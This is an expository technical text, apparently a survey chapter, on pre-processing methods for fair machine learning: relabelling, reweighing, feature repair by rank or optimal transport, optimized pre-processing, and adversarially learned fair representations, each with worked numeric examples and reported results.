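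Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(+ | e) = (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40% = 12 points.

They call the remaining 10 points bad discrimination. Using each programme's actual acceptance rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points. This would count some of the prejudice as legitimate, because prejudice has lowered the overall rate in medicine, where most applicants are women.

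Removing all 22 points would mean accepting 30% of each sex. Since women apply more often to the harder programme, this is possible only if programmes accept women at a higher rate than men. For example, medicine could accept 26% of women and 14% of men, and computer science 46% and 34%.

Local massaging avoids this by ranking and relabelling people within each programme until both sexes reach the estimated fair rate. In the example it changes 50 labels for each sex, whereas ordinary massaging would change 110. Local preferential sampling reaches the same rates by deleting and duplicating borderline records. When Žliobaitė and colleagues tested the methods on Adult, the ordinary versions produced reverse discrimination when marital status was the explanatory attribute, and less of it when the attribute was weekly working hours or age. The local versions brought bad discrimination close to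 zero in nearly all cases, and accuracy fell by at most 5%.

The result then depends on which features count as legitimate. The relationship column in Adult, for example, "explains" much of the gap in income only because it reveals sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. They also assume that nobody discriminated through the explaining feature, as an employer can by requiring more education than the job needs.

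### Correlation Tuning and influence-based weights

*Correlation Tuning*, a method from Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, changes the sex column instead of the labels or weights. It picks accepted men at random and records them as women until sex and label are uncorrelated in the training data. The number to recode is

k = (accepted men × rejected women − rejected men × accepted women) / all rejected people.

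For the ten applicants, k = (4 × 3 − 1 × 2)/4 = 2.5. If the file listed every applicant twice, the method would recode five of the eight accepted men as women. That would leave three accepted and two rejected men, and nine accepted and six rejected "women", so both groups would have a base rate of 60%.

Among people with otherwise identical features, being recorded as a woman is now associated with a better outcome than before. A classifier trained on this file learns to give women a bonus, which offsets its penalties for other features common among women. A second version searches for the share of men to recode that gives the best combined score for accuracy and fairness, and it may recode past the point of zero correlation to counteract proxies. With this version, a logistic regression on Adult correctly identified 36% of high-earning women, up from 18%. The gap between men's and women's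 rates of favourable predictions fell from 17 to 6 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 82% to 81%.

The bonus works only if the classifier uses sex as an input when it makes decisions. Labels and other features stay the same, so if a developer deletes the sex column before training, the tuned and original files become identical and the method has no effect.

Reweighing gives all accepted men the same weight, although some of their records may do more than others to make a model unfair. *IFFair*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), estimates the effect of each record separately. It first trains an ordinary model and then uses an influence function, which approximates how the model would change without a given record, to avoid retraining it thousands of times. The influence of record z on group a is

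I_a(z) = (Σ ∇L(z_j))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), summed over the members z_j of group a.

L is the loss, which measures the model's error on a record, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how the average loss curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹∇L(z) is roughly how far the parameters would move if z were missing, and the whole expression is the resulting change in the group's total loss. A negative value means that removing the record would lower the group's total loss.

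One version of IFFair finds the records that harm the disadvantaged group and help the advantaged group, and gives them all the same reduced weight, between 0 and 1. The other version reduces weights individually, by as little as possible while meeting targets for fairness and accuracy. The developer then retrains the model with the new weights.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the individual version of IFFair had mixed results with a neural network. On COMPAS, it reduced the racial gap in favourable predictions from 16.0 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.7%. A simpler scheme, which weights each combination of group and label by the inverse of its frequency, reduced the gap to 3.7 points, with an accuracy of 59.2%. On Adult, IFFair reduced the gap between men and women only from 19.3 to 17.3 points, though the simpler scheme slightly increased it. IFFair also loses some of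 the convenience of pre-processing, because its weights depend on the model that produced the gradients, whereas reweighing needs only the counts of each group and label.

### The hair-length objection

Kamiran and Calders wanted classifiers to use sex during training but not for decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this can be worse than using sex openly. A classifier that has to equalise acceptance rates without sex as an input must rely on other features that correlate with sex. It then becomes more likely to accept people with features typical of women, whether or not they are women.

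Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had always hired on work experience alone. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women five, so the company hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then trained a classifier under a constraint on the relationship between sex and its decisions. The classifier nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some long-haired men with too little experience.

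This experiment constrained training instead of altering the data, but reweighing can have the same effect. Suppose two candidates each have an estimated 50% chance of being hired, based on the original data. Judging by hair length, the first has an 80% chance of being a woman and the second has a 20% chance. If the learner sees hair length but not sex, the weights from the ten applicants raise the first candidate's estimated chance of being hired to 59% and lower the second's to 34%.

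Lipton and colleagues found a similar pattern in applications to a computer science master's programme. The real admission rates of men and women were almost equal, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Of the 43 applicants whom the constrained classifier newly rejected, five were women whose other features resembled those of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a classifier may favour applicants in subfields that more women choose, like human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning.

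They instead propose scoring everyone with an ordinary classifier and setting a different threshold for each sex. They prove that, if the scores are exact, this rule is the most accurate for any given pair of acceptance rates. It also preserves the ranking within each sex, so no woman loses her place to a less qualified woman because of her hair. In the admissions data, thresholds could make women's acceptance rate equal to men's with accuracy less than one point below the constrained classifier's. The constrained classifier never raised women's acceptance rate above 77.6% of men's.

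Thresholds, however, require the decision-maker to use sex openly, which Kamiran and Calders ruled out partly for legal reasons. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of using sex openly is debated, but they doubt that the law should treat a classifier that reconstructs sex from other features more favourably.

A developer can also remove features that have no bearing on the job, such as hair length. This does not help with features such as an applicant's subfield, which may be relevant and also reveal sex. A shift towards such features is not always unjust. In the earlier regression on the prejudiced interviewers' ratings, it would undo part of the unfair penalty on part-time work. In the hiring simulation, however, the old decisions depended only on experience, so the bonus for long hair did not correct any unfairness.

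Other researchers have tried to remove the prejudice without moving its effects to proxies. The previous section described an approach that keeps the protected attribute in training and then enters the same value for everyone. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, 2019) and *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) instead average the model's predictions over all possible values, in the same proportions for everyone. In the hair-length simulation, such a model would ignore hair and hire on experience, which would leave women with the lower hiring rate. The method therefore suits a developer who wants to remove prejudice from past decisions, but not one who wants equal acceptance rates.

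## Changing feature values so that groups have the same distribution

Relabelling and reweighing leave the features unchanged, so a classifier can still use proxies for sex in them. Other methods change the features. For example, if men and women have the same distribution of test scores, knowing someone's score alone doesn't help predict their sex. Making all the features jointly independent of sex would guarantee demographic parity.

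*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known of these methods, which later researchers call the disparate impact remover. It tests whether the features reveal the protected attribute and repairs those that do.

### Testing whether the features reveal the group

The test is to train a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the other features. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. If 90% of the people in a file are men, guessing "man" every time is right 90% of the time. Feldman and colleagues therefore use the balanced error rate (BER), which averages the error rates for the two groups:

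BER = ½ × [P(guess "woman" | man) + P(guess "man" | woman)].

Guessing "man" every time has a BER of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

This number limits how unequal decisions can be. Suppose a hiring classifier accepts a share m of men and a share w of women, and we guess "man" for everyone it accepts and "woman" for everyone it rejects. The guesses are wrong for a share 1 − m of the men and w of the women, so the BER is (1 − m + w)/2. If the classifier fails the 0.8 benchmark for the disparate-impact ratio, m is greater than 1.25w and the BER is below 1/2 − w/8. Since the decisions came from the features, these guesses predict sex from the features. So if nobody can predict sex from the features with a BER below 1/2 − w/8, no classifier that accepts a share w of women can fail the benchmark.

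Employers accepted 40% of the women among the ten job applicants, so the threshold is 45%. Guessing "woman" for education applicants and "man" for everyone else is wrong for two of the five women and none of the men, a BER of 20%. Using ethnicity and degree as well lowers the BER to 10%. The only remaining mistake is applicant 10, a woman who has the same three features as applicants 1 and 3, who are men. The file fails the test because both BERs are well below the threshold.

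Passing the test is harder to interpret, because the guarantee covers every possible predictor but a developer can try only a few. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) shows that the lowest possible BER is (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall within any one set of feature values. With many features, d is hard to estimate from a limited sample.

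The test is also weak when few women succeed. At w = 4%, the threshold is 49.5%, so decisions could fail the benchmark with a BER only slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it does not intend to hire, which lowers the share of women it accepts.

### Repairing a feature by rank

The repair replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a common distribution. For a person in group s with value x, the new value is

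x̄ = F_A⁻¹(F_s(x)).

F_s(x) is the share of the group with values up to x, which gives the person's rank. F_A⁻¹ turns the rank back into a value, using the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint of their two values. The table shows the repair for five men and five women who took the same test.

| Rank within sex | Man's score | Woman's score | Both, full repair | Man, half repair | Woman, half repair |
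|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 52 | 40 | 46 | 49 | 43 |
| 2 | 64 | 48 | 56 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | 72 | 60 | 66 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 80 | 68 | 74 | 77 | 71 |
| 5 | 92 | 76 | 84 | 88 | 80 |

With the original scores, three men and one woman reach a pass mark of 70. After full repair, two men and two women do, and the numbers are also equal at any other pass mark. Full repair keeps the order within each sex but changes the order between the sexes. The man with 80 originally scored higher than the woman with 76, but full repair gives him 74 and her 84.

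The method thus treats people at the same rank in their own groups as equally good. This makes sense for the college in the earlier example, where lower scores reflected less coaching. If the gap in scores reflects a real difference in later performance, the repair puts some weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas rule that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the state university. The rule ranks students within schools rather than within races, but school correlates with race.

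### Partial repair

To preserve more information, a developer can move each value only part of the way to its fully repaired value. In the "geometric" version, the new value is (1 − λ) × original + λ × fully repaired, where λ is between 0 and 1. The last two columns of the table use λ = 0.5. Two men and two women reach 70, but two men and only one woman reach 75. Partial repair can therefore produce parity at one threshold and not at another.

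Del Barrio and colleagues raise the more serious objection that partial repair may not hide the group at all. Suppose women's scores lie evenly between 40 and 50 and men's between 60 and 70. Half repair moves women to between 45 and 55 and men to between 55 and 65. The groups are closer together, but a classifier can still tell them apart perfectly. If the original ranges were further apart, this would remain true for values of λ close to 1.

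They propose random repair instead, which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. The total variation distance is then at most 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.5 nobody can predict sex with a BER below 25%. But random repair can change the order within a group. For example, a woman whose score rises from 45 to 55 overtakes one whose score stays at 49.

In Feldman and colleagues' tests, full repair lowered accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. They measured balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label. Repairing the Adult dataset for sex reduced it from about 74% to 72%. Repairing the German credit dataset for age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They suspect that the datasets' labels explain the difference.

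The result on Adult is less impressive than it looks because the test left out part of the data. The method needs values that it can rank, so Feldman and colleagues first removed all unordered categories, including the relationship column, a strong proxy for sex. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much repair would reduce accuracy on the full dataset.

*The more the merrier* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a paper on credit scoring, also warns that full repair greatly reduces a classifier's ability to predict. It argues that equal acceptance rates are the wrong goal for loans because a default hurts the borrower more than the bank, so lending more to a group with a higher default rate could harm the people it was meant to help.

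### Features that reveal the group only in combination

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, which can leave combinations of features that reveal the group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a maths test and a language test, scoring either 40 or 60 on each. Half the men score 40 on both tests and half score 60 on both, while half the women score 40 in maths and 60 in language and the other half score the reverse. Each test already has the same distribution for men and women, so the repair changes nothing, but the two scores together still reveal each person's group.

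| Maths | Language | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

On each test, half the men and half the women score 60, so the repair changes nothing. But an employer who requires 60 on both tests accepts half the men and no women.

In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) repair the features one after another. The first feature is repaired by rank within each group, as before. The second is repaired by rank among people with the same group and the same repaired first feature, and so on. In the example, all men with 60 in maths also have 60 in language, so they tie. Johndrow and Lum break such ties by drawing ranks at random. Each combination of scores then has a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women, but the language score is now random.

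The random ranks also let the method repair yes-or-no features. In the earlier regression example, 80% of women and 20% of men had worked part-time. To bring both groups to 50%, the method changes 37.5% of the women's "yes" answers to "no" and 37.5% of the men's "no" answers to "yes". It leaves all other answers unchanged.

Johndrow and Lum compared separate and chained repairs in a simulation with 10,000 people. Separate repairs still left one group with many more very high predictions than the other, while chained repairs made the distributions of predictions almost identical. They then applied the chain to the Broward County data, with race as the protected attribute, and again got nearly identical distributions while losing only a little accuracy. The result depends on how well the developer models each feature given all the earlier ones. The repaired features are also harder to interpret,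 since each contains only what the group and the earlier features could not predict.

### Moving whole records with optimal transport

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, offers a way to repair all features at once. Del Barrio and colleagues move each group to the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution ν that minimises

π₀ W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁ W²(μ₁, ν).

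Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' distributions, and π₀ and π₁ are their shares of the population. W² is the average squared distance records must move. For a single feature and two groups of equal size, this gives the same midpoints as Feldman and colleagues' method.

With several features, the algorithm pairs women's records with men's so that the total squared distance between paired records is as small as possible, then moves both records in each pair to a point between them. In the two-test example, it can pair women who scored 60 in maths and 40 in language with men who scored 60 on both. Both groups then get 60 in maths and 50 in language, while the remaining women and men get 40 in maths and 50 in language. Each sex now has the same combinations of scores in the same proportions, and the maths scores are unchanged. But everyone's language score is now 50, so removing the combination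 that revealed sex has again erased the information in one of the two tests.

When the groups differ in size, one record may have several partners. Averaging over the partners gives each person a single new record but does not make the groups' distributions exactly equal. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split the record into weighted copies, one for each partner. They also prove that if the chance of a favourable label changes smoothly with the features, the loss of accuracy has an upper limit that is smaller when records move less. The barycenter minimises this limit, but not necessarily the loss itself.

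Much recent work is about computing barycenters for larger datasets. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) compares a new algorithm with four based on neural networks, on datasets including Adult and COMPAS. It also proposes repairing features and labels together, which gives the groups the same base rate. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trains a logistic regression on data repaired by different algorithms and compares accuracy and disparate impact. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also covers methods that use optimal transport to reweight the data instead of repairing them.

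A better algorithm for equalizing the groups' distributions does not show whether they should be equal. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) argues that methods aimed at demographic parity generally cannot guarantee causal fairness, which concerns how the protected attribute influences the outcome. Barycenter methods treat a difference that arises through a legitimate cause the same as one that arises through prejudice.

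### Optimized pre-processing

*Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) directly limits how much one person's record may change, which none of the rank-based repairs do. Its method changes features and labels together, at random, according to a table of probabilities. For example, it might leave the record of a 23-year-old man with a new arrest unchanged 70% of the time, remove the arrest 20% of the time and move him to an older age group 10% of the time.

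An optimisation program chooses the probabilities. Writing X̂ and Ŷ for the new features and label, it minimises

Δ(P(X̂, Ŷ), P(X, Y)),

the difference between the new and the original data as a whole, under two limits:

|P(Ŷ = y | S = a) / P(Ŷ = y | S = b) − 1| ≤ ε for all groups a and b and both labels y

E[δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | S = s, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c for every combination of s, x and y.

The first constraint limits how much the label depends on the protected attribute. With ε = 0.1, no group's rate of either label may be more than 10% above another's. The second constraint limits distortion. The developer sets a penalty δ for each possible change, and the expected penalty must not exceed c for any type of person. Without this limit, the program could replace everyone's record with a random draw from the original file. The data as a whole would look the same and the label would be independent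 of the protected attribute, but the records would no longer describe the people they belong to.

*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, an earlier version of the paper, applied the method to the COMPAS data with sex and race as protected attributes and ε = 0.1.

| Group | Re-arrest rate before | Re-arrest rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
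| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Calmon and colleagues set a prohibitive penalty on adding a re-arrest to anyone's record, so the program could equalise the rates only by removing re-arrests, mostly those of Black men. The new data therefore contain fewer re-arrests, and a model trained on them would underestimate how often defendants are arrested again. The limits can also be impossible to satisfy together. With a stricter limit on distortion, the program found no solution once ε fell to around 0.2.

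The published version tests classifiers trained on the new data. On COMPAS, with race as the only protected attribute, deleting the race column reduced discrimination but left much of it. Optimized pre-processing brought discrimination close to the targets of 0.05 and 0.1, but it reduced accuracy more than a learned encoder did, which replaces the features with a new representation. Calmon and colleagues suggest that the encoder did better because it could use any representation, whereas their method had to keep the original features and stay within the distortion limit.

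On the Adult dataset, deleting the sex column reduced discrimination considerably, and optimized pre-processing reduced it further, again with some loss of accuracy. Deletion had almost no effect in Kamiran and Calders' test, probably because their data included the relationship column, whereas Calmon and colleagues kept only age and education as features.

Calmon and colleagues had to use few features because the table of probabilities grows very quickly as features are added. The COMPAS experiment with sex and race used three age groups, two degrees of charge and three categories of prior offences, which make 18 combinations. With two labels and four groups, there are 144 types of person, and the method can change the features and label of each type to any of 36 combinations, so the table has 5,184 probabilities. Ten more yes-or-no features would raise this to about 5.4 billion. Most types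 of person would also be missing from the data, which would then give no reliable estimate of how common they are. Calmon and colleagues suggest grouping similar records first when there are many features.

### Repairing new cases

If a classifier is trained on repaired data, each new applicant's features must be repaired too. The methods above need the applicant's protected attribute to do this. In the five-score example, full repair changes a man's score of 64 to 56. A woman's score of 64 becomes 70, because it is halfway between two women's scores that become 66 and 74. The applicant's sex is not an input to the classifier, but the decision still depends on it, which the law may prohibit.

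Optimized pre-processing also needs the attribute for new cases. Since their labels are unknown, it averages the table over the labels that people with the same features and group usually have. Its guarantee assumes that the classifier can use the attribute. If the developer has to withhold the attribute from the classifier, the method needs an extra constraint that makes the optimisation much harder to solve. Because the method draws new values at random, two applicants with identical records may receive different decisions.

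A repair based on optimal transport is also hard to apply to new cases, because it pairs up only the records in the original file. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) fills in the values between these records so that the repair covers people outside the file. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) learns a repair from a small research dataset and applies it to a larger archive.

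In *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, Zhou and Mareček (2023) apply the same map to everyone, so they don't use individuals' protected attributes. They compute the map from the two groups' feature distributions in a wider population. This works only if the data to be repaired are an unbiased sample of that population. Such a map may also have to discard more information than one that uses protected attributes. For example, if a yes-or-no feature is more common among women than men, a map that treats everyone with the same answer alike can equalise the groups exactly only by making "yes" and "no" indistinguishable.

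## Learning representations that hide group membership

The repairs in the previous section keep each feature recognisable, so people can still read a repaired test score as a test score. If nobody needs to read the features, a developer can turn each person's record into a new list of numbers, called a representation, which should predict well without revealing the protected attribute. One organisation, such as a regulator or the owner of the data, can prepare the representation and let others train their own classifiers on it.

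### Sharing prototypes equally

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by how closely they resemble each of K prototypes. A prototype is an invented record with a value for every feature, and the algorithm learns what those values should be. A person with features x belongs to prototype k to the degree

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

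where v_k is the prototype's record and d measures distance. With two prototypes at the same distance, each gets a share of 50%. If one is nearer by one unit, its share is 73%. These K shares replace the person's record.

The algorithm chooses the prototypes to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.

- L_z = Σ_k |M_k⁺ − M_k⁻| measures parity. M_k⁺ is the average share of prototype k in the protected group, and M_k⁻ is its average share among everyone else.
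- L_x is the squared error when a person's features are estimated as the average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's shares. It preserves information that later tasks may need.
- L_y is the error in predicting the label. Each prototype has a score w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted chance of the favourable label is Σ_k P(Z = k | x) w_k.

The weights A_z, A_x and A_y balance the loss terms. If L_z were the only term, giving everyone identical shares would be a perfect solution, but the representation would be useless. When L_z is zero, both groups have the same average predicted probability, because the prediction is a weighted sum of the shares.

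Zemel and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and German credit datasets and on the records of 147,473 patients. In all three, it made the gap between groups very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. Massaging also did well on Adult but much worse on the patient data. On Adult, no prototype's average share differed between men and women by more than 0.27 percentage points. The researchers also used a representation trained to predict income to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a linear model trained on the original features, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

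But equal averages don't hide sex from someone who sees the individual shares. Suppose every man has shares of 50% in each of two prototypes, while half the women have 90% and 10% and the other half 10% and 90%. L_z is zero, but the shares reveal everyone's sex. If the first prototype scores 1 and the second 0, a threshold of 0.6 accepts half the women and no men. Zemel and colleagues checked for leakage with a predictor that was a weighted sum of the shares. In this example, such a predictor would give men and women the same average score and miss the difference.

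### Training against an adversary

A more demanding approach is to train a flexible classifier to predict the protected attribute and keep changing the representation until that classifier fails. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, do this with four neural networks. An encoder f turns the features x into a representation z. From z, a predictor g estimates the label, a decoder k reconstructs the features, and an adversary h estimates the protected attribute. Training solves

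min over f, g, k, max over h: α E‖x − k(z)‖² + β D − γ E[log P_g(Y | z)],

where D = E[log P_h(S | z)].

D is the average log-probability that the adversary assigns to a person's actual group. With two equally large groups, D is −0.69 for an adversary that always assigns 50% to each group and 0 for a perfect one. The algorithm alternates between updating the adversary to increase D and updating the other networks to reduce D and keep the reconstruction and prediction errors small.

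Edwards and Storkey compared their method with that of Zemel and colleagues on Adult and on about 100,000 hospital records, with race as the protected attribute. Their method balanced accuracy and parity better at most of the settings they tried. But they acknowledge that expecting the adversary to reach its optimum during training is unrealistic. The encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if the adversary is too poor.

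Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, match the adversary's objective to the chosen measure of fairness. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises

P(guess a | S = a) + P(guess b | S = b) − 1.

This is one minus twice the balanced error rate from the previous section. Madras and colleagues prove that the gap in acceptance rates for any classifier trained on the representation is at most the best possible adversary's score. The reasoning is the same as in Feldman and colleagues' test. The classifier's decisions can serve as guesses about people's group, and the best possible adversary guesses at least as well. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the objective measures its success separately for each label.

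Averaging within each group matters when one group is much larger. In an example from Madras and colleagues, group a makes up 95% of the population and the representation is a single bit, which is 1 for 3% of group a and 40% of group b. Group a is more likely whether the bit is 0 or 1, so an adversary trained on ordinary log-loss would guess group a for everyone. Yet a classifier that accepted everyone whose bit is 1 would have a gap of 37 percentage points between the two groups' acceptance rates.

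They also tested whether the protection lasts when others use the representation. They trained an encoder on health records, using whether a patient was above or below age 70 as the protected attribute, and then froze it. They trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, each predicting insurance claims for a particular medical condition. In seven of the ten tasks, their representation came closer to equalized odds than all four alternatives. On average, it reduced the violation of equalized odds by about 20% relative to training on the original records. For one condition, however, the gaps between the age groups in false-positive and false-negative rates still added up to 44 points, down from 51. A newly trained classifier could also identify a patient's age group from the representation 76.1% of the time, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

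### Tweets that still revealed race

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much demographic information a new classifier can recover after adversarial training. Their encoder was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word and produces a single vector. They trained it on about 160,000 tweets to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. The positive and negative labels were based on emojis, which they had removed from the tweets.

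The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from a dataset in which they were inferred from authors' locations and words, so they mainly distinguish African-American English from Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time for every task and attribute.

During training, an adversary with one hidden layer predicted the attribute from the encoder's vector. The algorithm reversed the adversary's gradient before passing it to the encoder, so the encoder changed in the direction that increased the adversary's errors. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in every case. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, called the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same tweets.

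| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training | Task accuracy without adversarial training | Task accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

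Adversarial training reduced leakage in every case but never eliminated it. For gender, it removed less than a fifth of the attacker's advantage over guessing. In the sentiment task, the attacker identified race more accurately on tweets outside the encoder's training data (59.7% versus 56.0%).

Leakage was also greater when the attribute correlated with the task. Elazar and Goldberg built a dataset in which one racial group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other wrote most of the negative ones. The attacker then predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without adversarial training and 60.6% with it.

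They tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer, giving it more weight in the objective, or training several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the balanced sentiment task to 54.8%. With ten, the system could no longer learn the main task. No setting was best for all tasks and attributes, and none removed all the leakage.

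New attackers could recover the attribute even from the tweets the encoder had trained on, with accuracies between 58% and 64%, so overfitting alone does not explain the leakage. When the researchers combined parts of a leaky encoder with parts of a better-protected one, they found that most of the leakage came from the part that reads the sequence, although the word vectors also contributed. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly tended to contain rare words. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that training had updated the vectors of rare words too seldom to remove their association with one group.

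Larger pretrained language models have since replaced LSTMs, but Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover protected attributes even after the language model itself was fine-tuned to hide them.

### Why an adversary at chance level proves little

The theorem of Madras and colleagues concerns the best possible adversary, but the adversary used in training has to keep relearning as the encoder changes. Suppose one number in the representation is high for women and low for men, and the adversary has learned this rule. If the encoder's next updates reverse the pattern, the adversary's guesses become wrong, although the number reveals sex as clearly as before. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the pattern can reverse again. The adversary's accuracy could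 therefore stay around 50% even though the representation has lost no information about sex. An attacker trained after the encoder has stopped changing could recover that information by learning a single rule.

The adversary may also be too simple. In the earlier example, a maths score and a language score revealed sex only in combination. A logistic regression trained on the two scores would give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman, whereas a small neural network could learn to tell men and women apart perfectly. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of adversarial training, warns that a strong adversary may recover information that a weak one missed.

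Even modest leakage allows substantial discrimination. If the groups are equally large and an attacker guesses group membership correctly 56% of the time, someone who wanted to discriminate could use those guesses as decisions and accept one group 2 × 56 − 100 = 12 percentage points more often than the other. With an accuracy of 63.1%, the gap would be 26 points. A better attacker could widen these gaps, though a classifier trained only for accuracy might have much smaller ones.

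### The error that parity requires

A representation that hides the group completely limits how accurate predictions can be if the groups' base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

Suppose 60% of group a and 30% of group b have the favourable label, and a classifier accepts a share q of each group. If q is 45%, it accepts 15% too few people in group a, so at least 15% of its decisions there are wrong. It also accepts 15% too many in group b, so at least 15% of those decisions are wrong too. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate. Therefore

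Err_a + Err_b ≥ |0.6 − q| + |q − 0.3| ≥ 0.3.

| Acceptance rate q in both groups | Minimum error in group a | Minimum error in group b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

At least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more, though the overall error rate can still be low if that group is small. Allowing a gap between the groups' acceptance rates lowers the minimum sum of their error rates by the size of the gap, so a 10-point gap would reduce it from 30% to 20%.

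This bound applies to every classifier that satisfies parity, whatever its inputs, so no encoder can avoid it. But an error here means any disagreement with the recorded label, and some of those disagreements may correct prejudiced decisions.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on Adult. In their version of the data, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Without an adversary, acceptance rates differed by 18.9 points and the two groups' error rates added up to 27.5%. An adversary with a weight of 5 reduced the gap to 3.2 points and raised the sum only to 29.5%. The increase was small because the original network's sum was already above 16.5%, the minimum the bound allows for a 3.2-point gap. Increasing the weight to 50 reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the sum to 36.0%.

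Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups and the labels contain little noise, a representation with the same distribution in both groups brings their error rates closer together. On Adult, however, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only slightly, from 11.5 points without an adversary to 10.6 with an adversary weight of 5.

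### Fairness for unknown later tasks

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a fair representation would make any classifier trained on it fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no fixed representation can guarantee this for every later task.

Demographic parity can fail when a representation is reused, because different tasks involve different people. Suppose a representation assigns each person to prototype A or B. In the data used to build it, half the men and half the women belong to A, so a classifier that accepts everyone in A satisfies parity. If 80% of the men and 30% of the women who apply to a university programme belong to A, the same classifier's acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points. Lechner and colleagues show that only classifiers that treat everyone identically satisfy parity under every such change.

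Equalized odds can fail even if the population stays the same, because it depends on each task's labels. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can allow accurate predictions for two different tasks and guarantee equalized odds for both, unless the groups have equal base rates in each task. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women would repay a loan, and that within each sex repayment is unrelated to finishing a college course. If a representation allows perfect prediction of repayment, a college could use it to admit only the people who would repay. It would then accept 60% of the men who would finish the course but only 30% of the women who would.

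A college that cared about accuracy would have no reason to do this. The impossibility results concern guarantees that cover every classifier someone could build, including one designed to discriminate. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users, who want to discriminate, from users who care only about accuracy and users who want to be fair. They show that the effect of adding or deleting a feature depends on the type of user and on which other features are available, so nobody can judge a feature's fairness in isolation.

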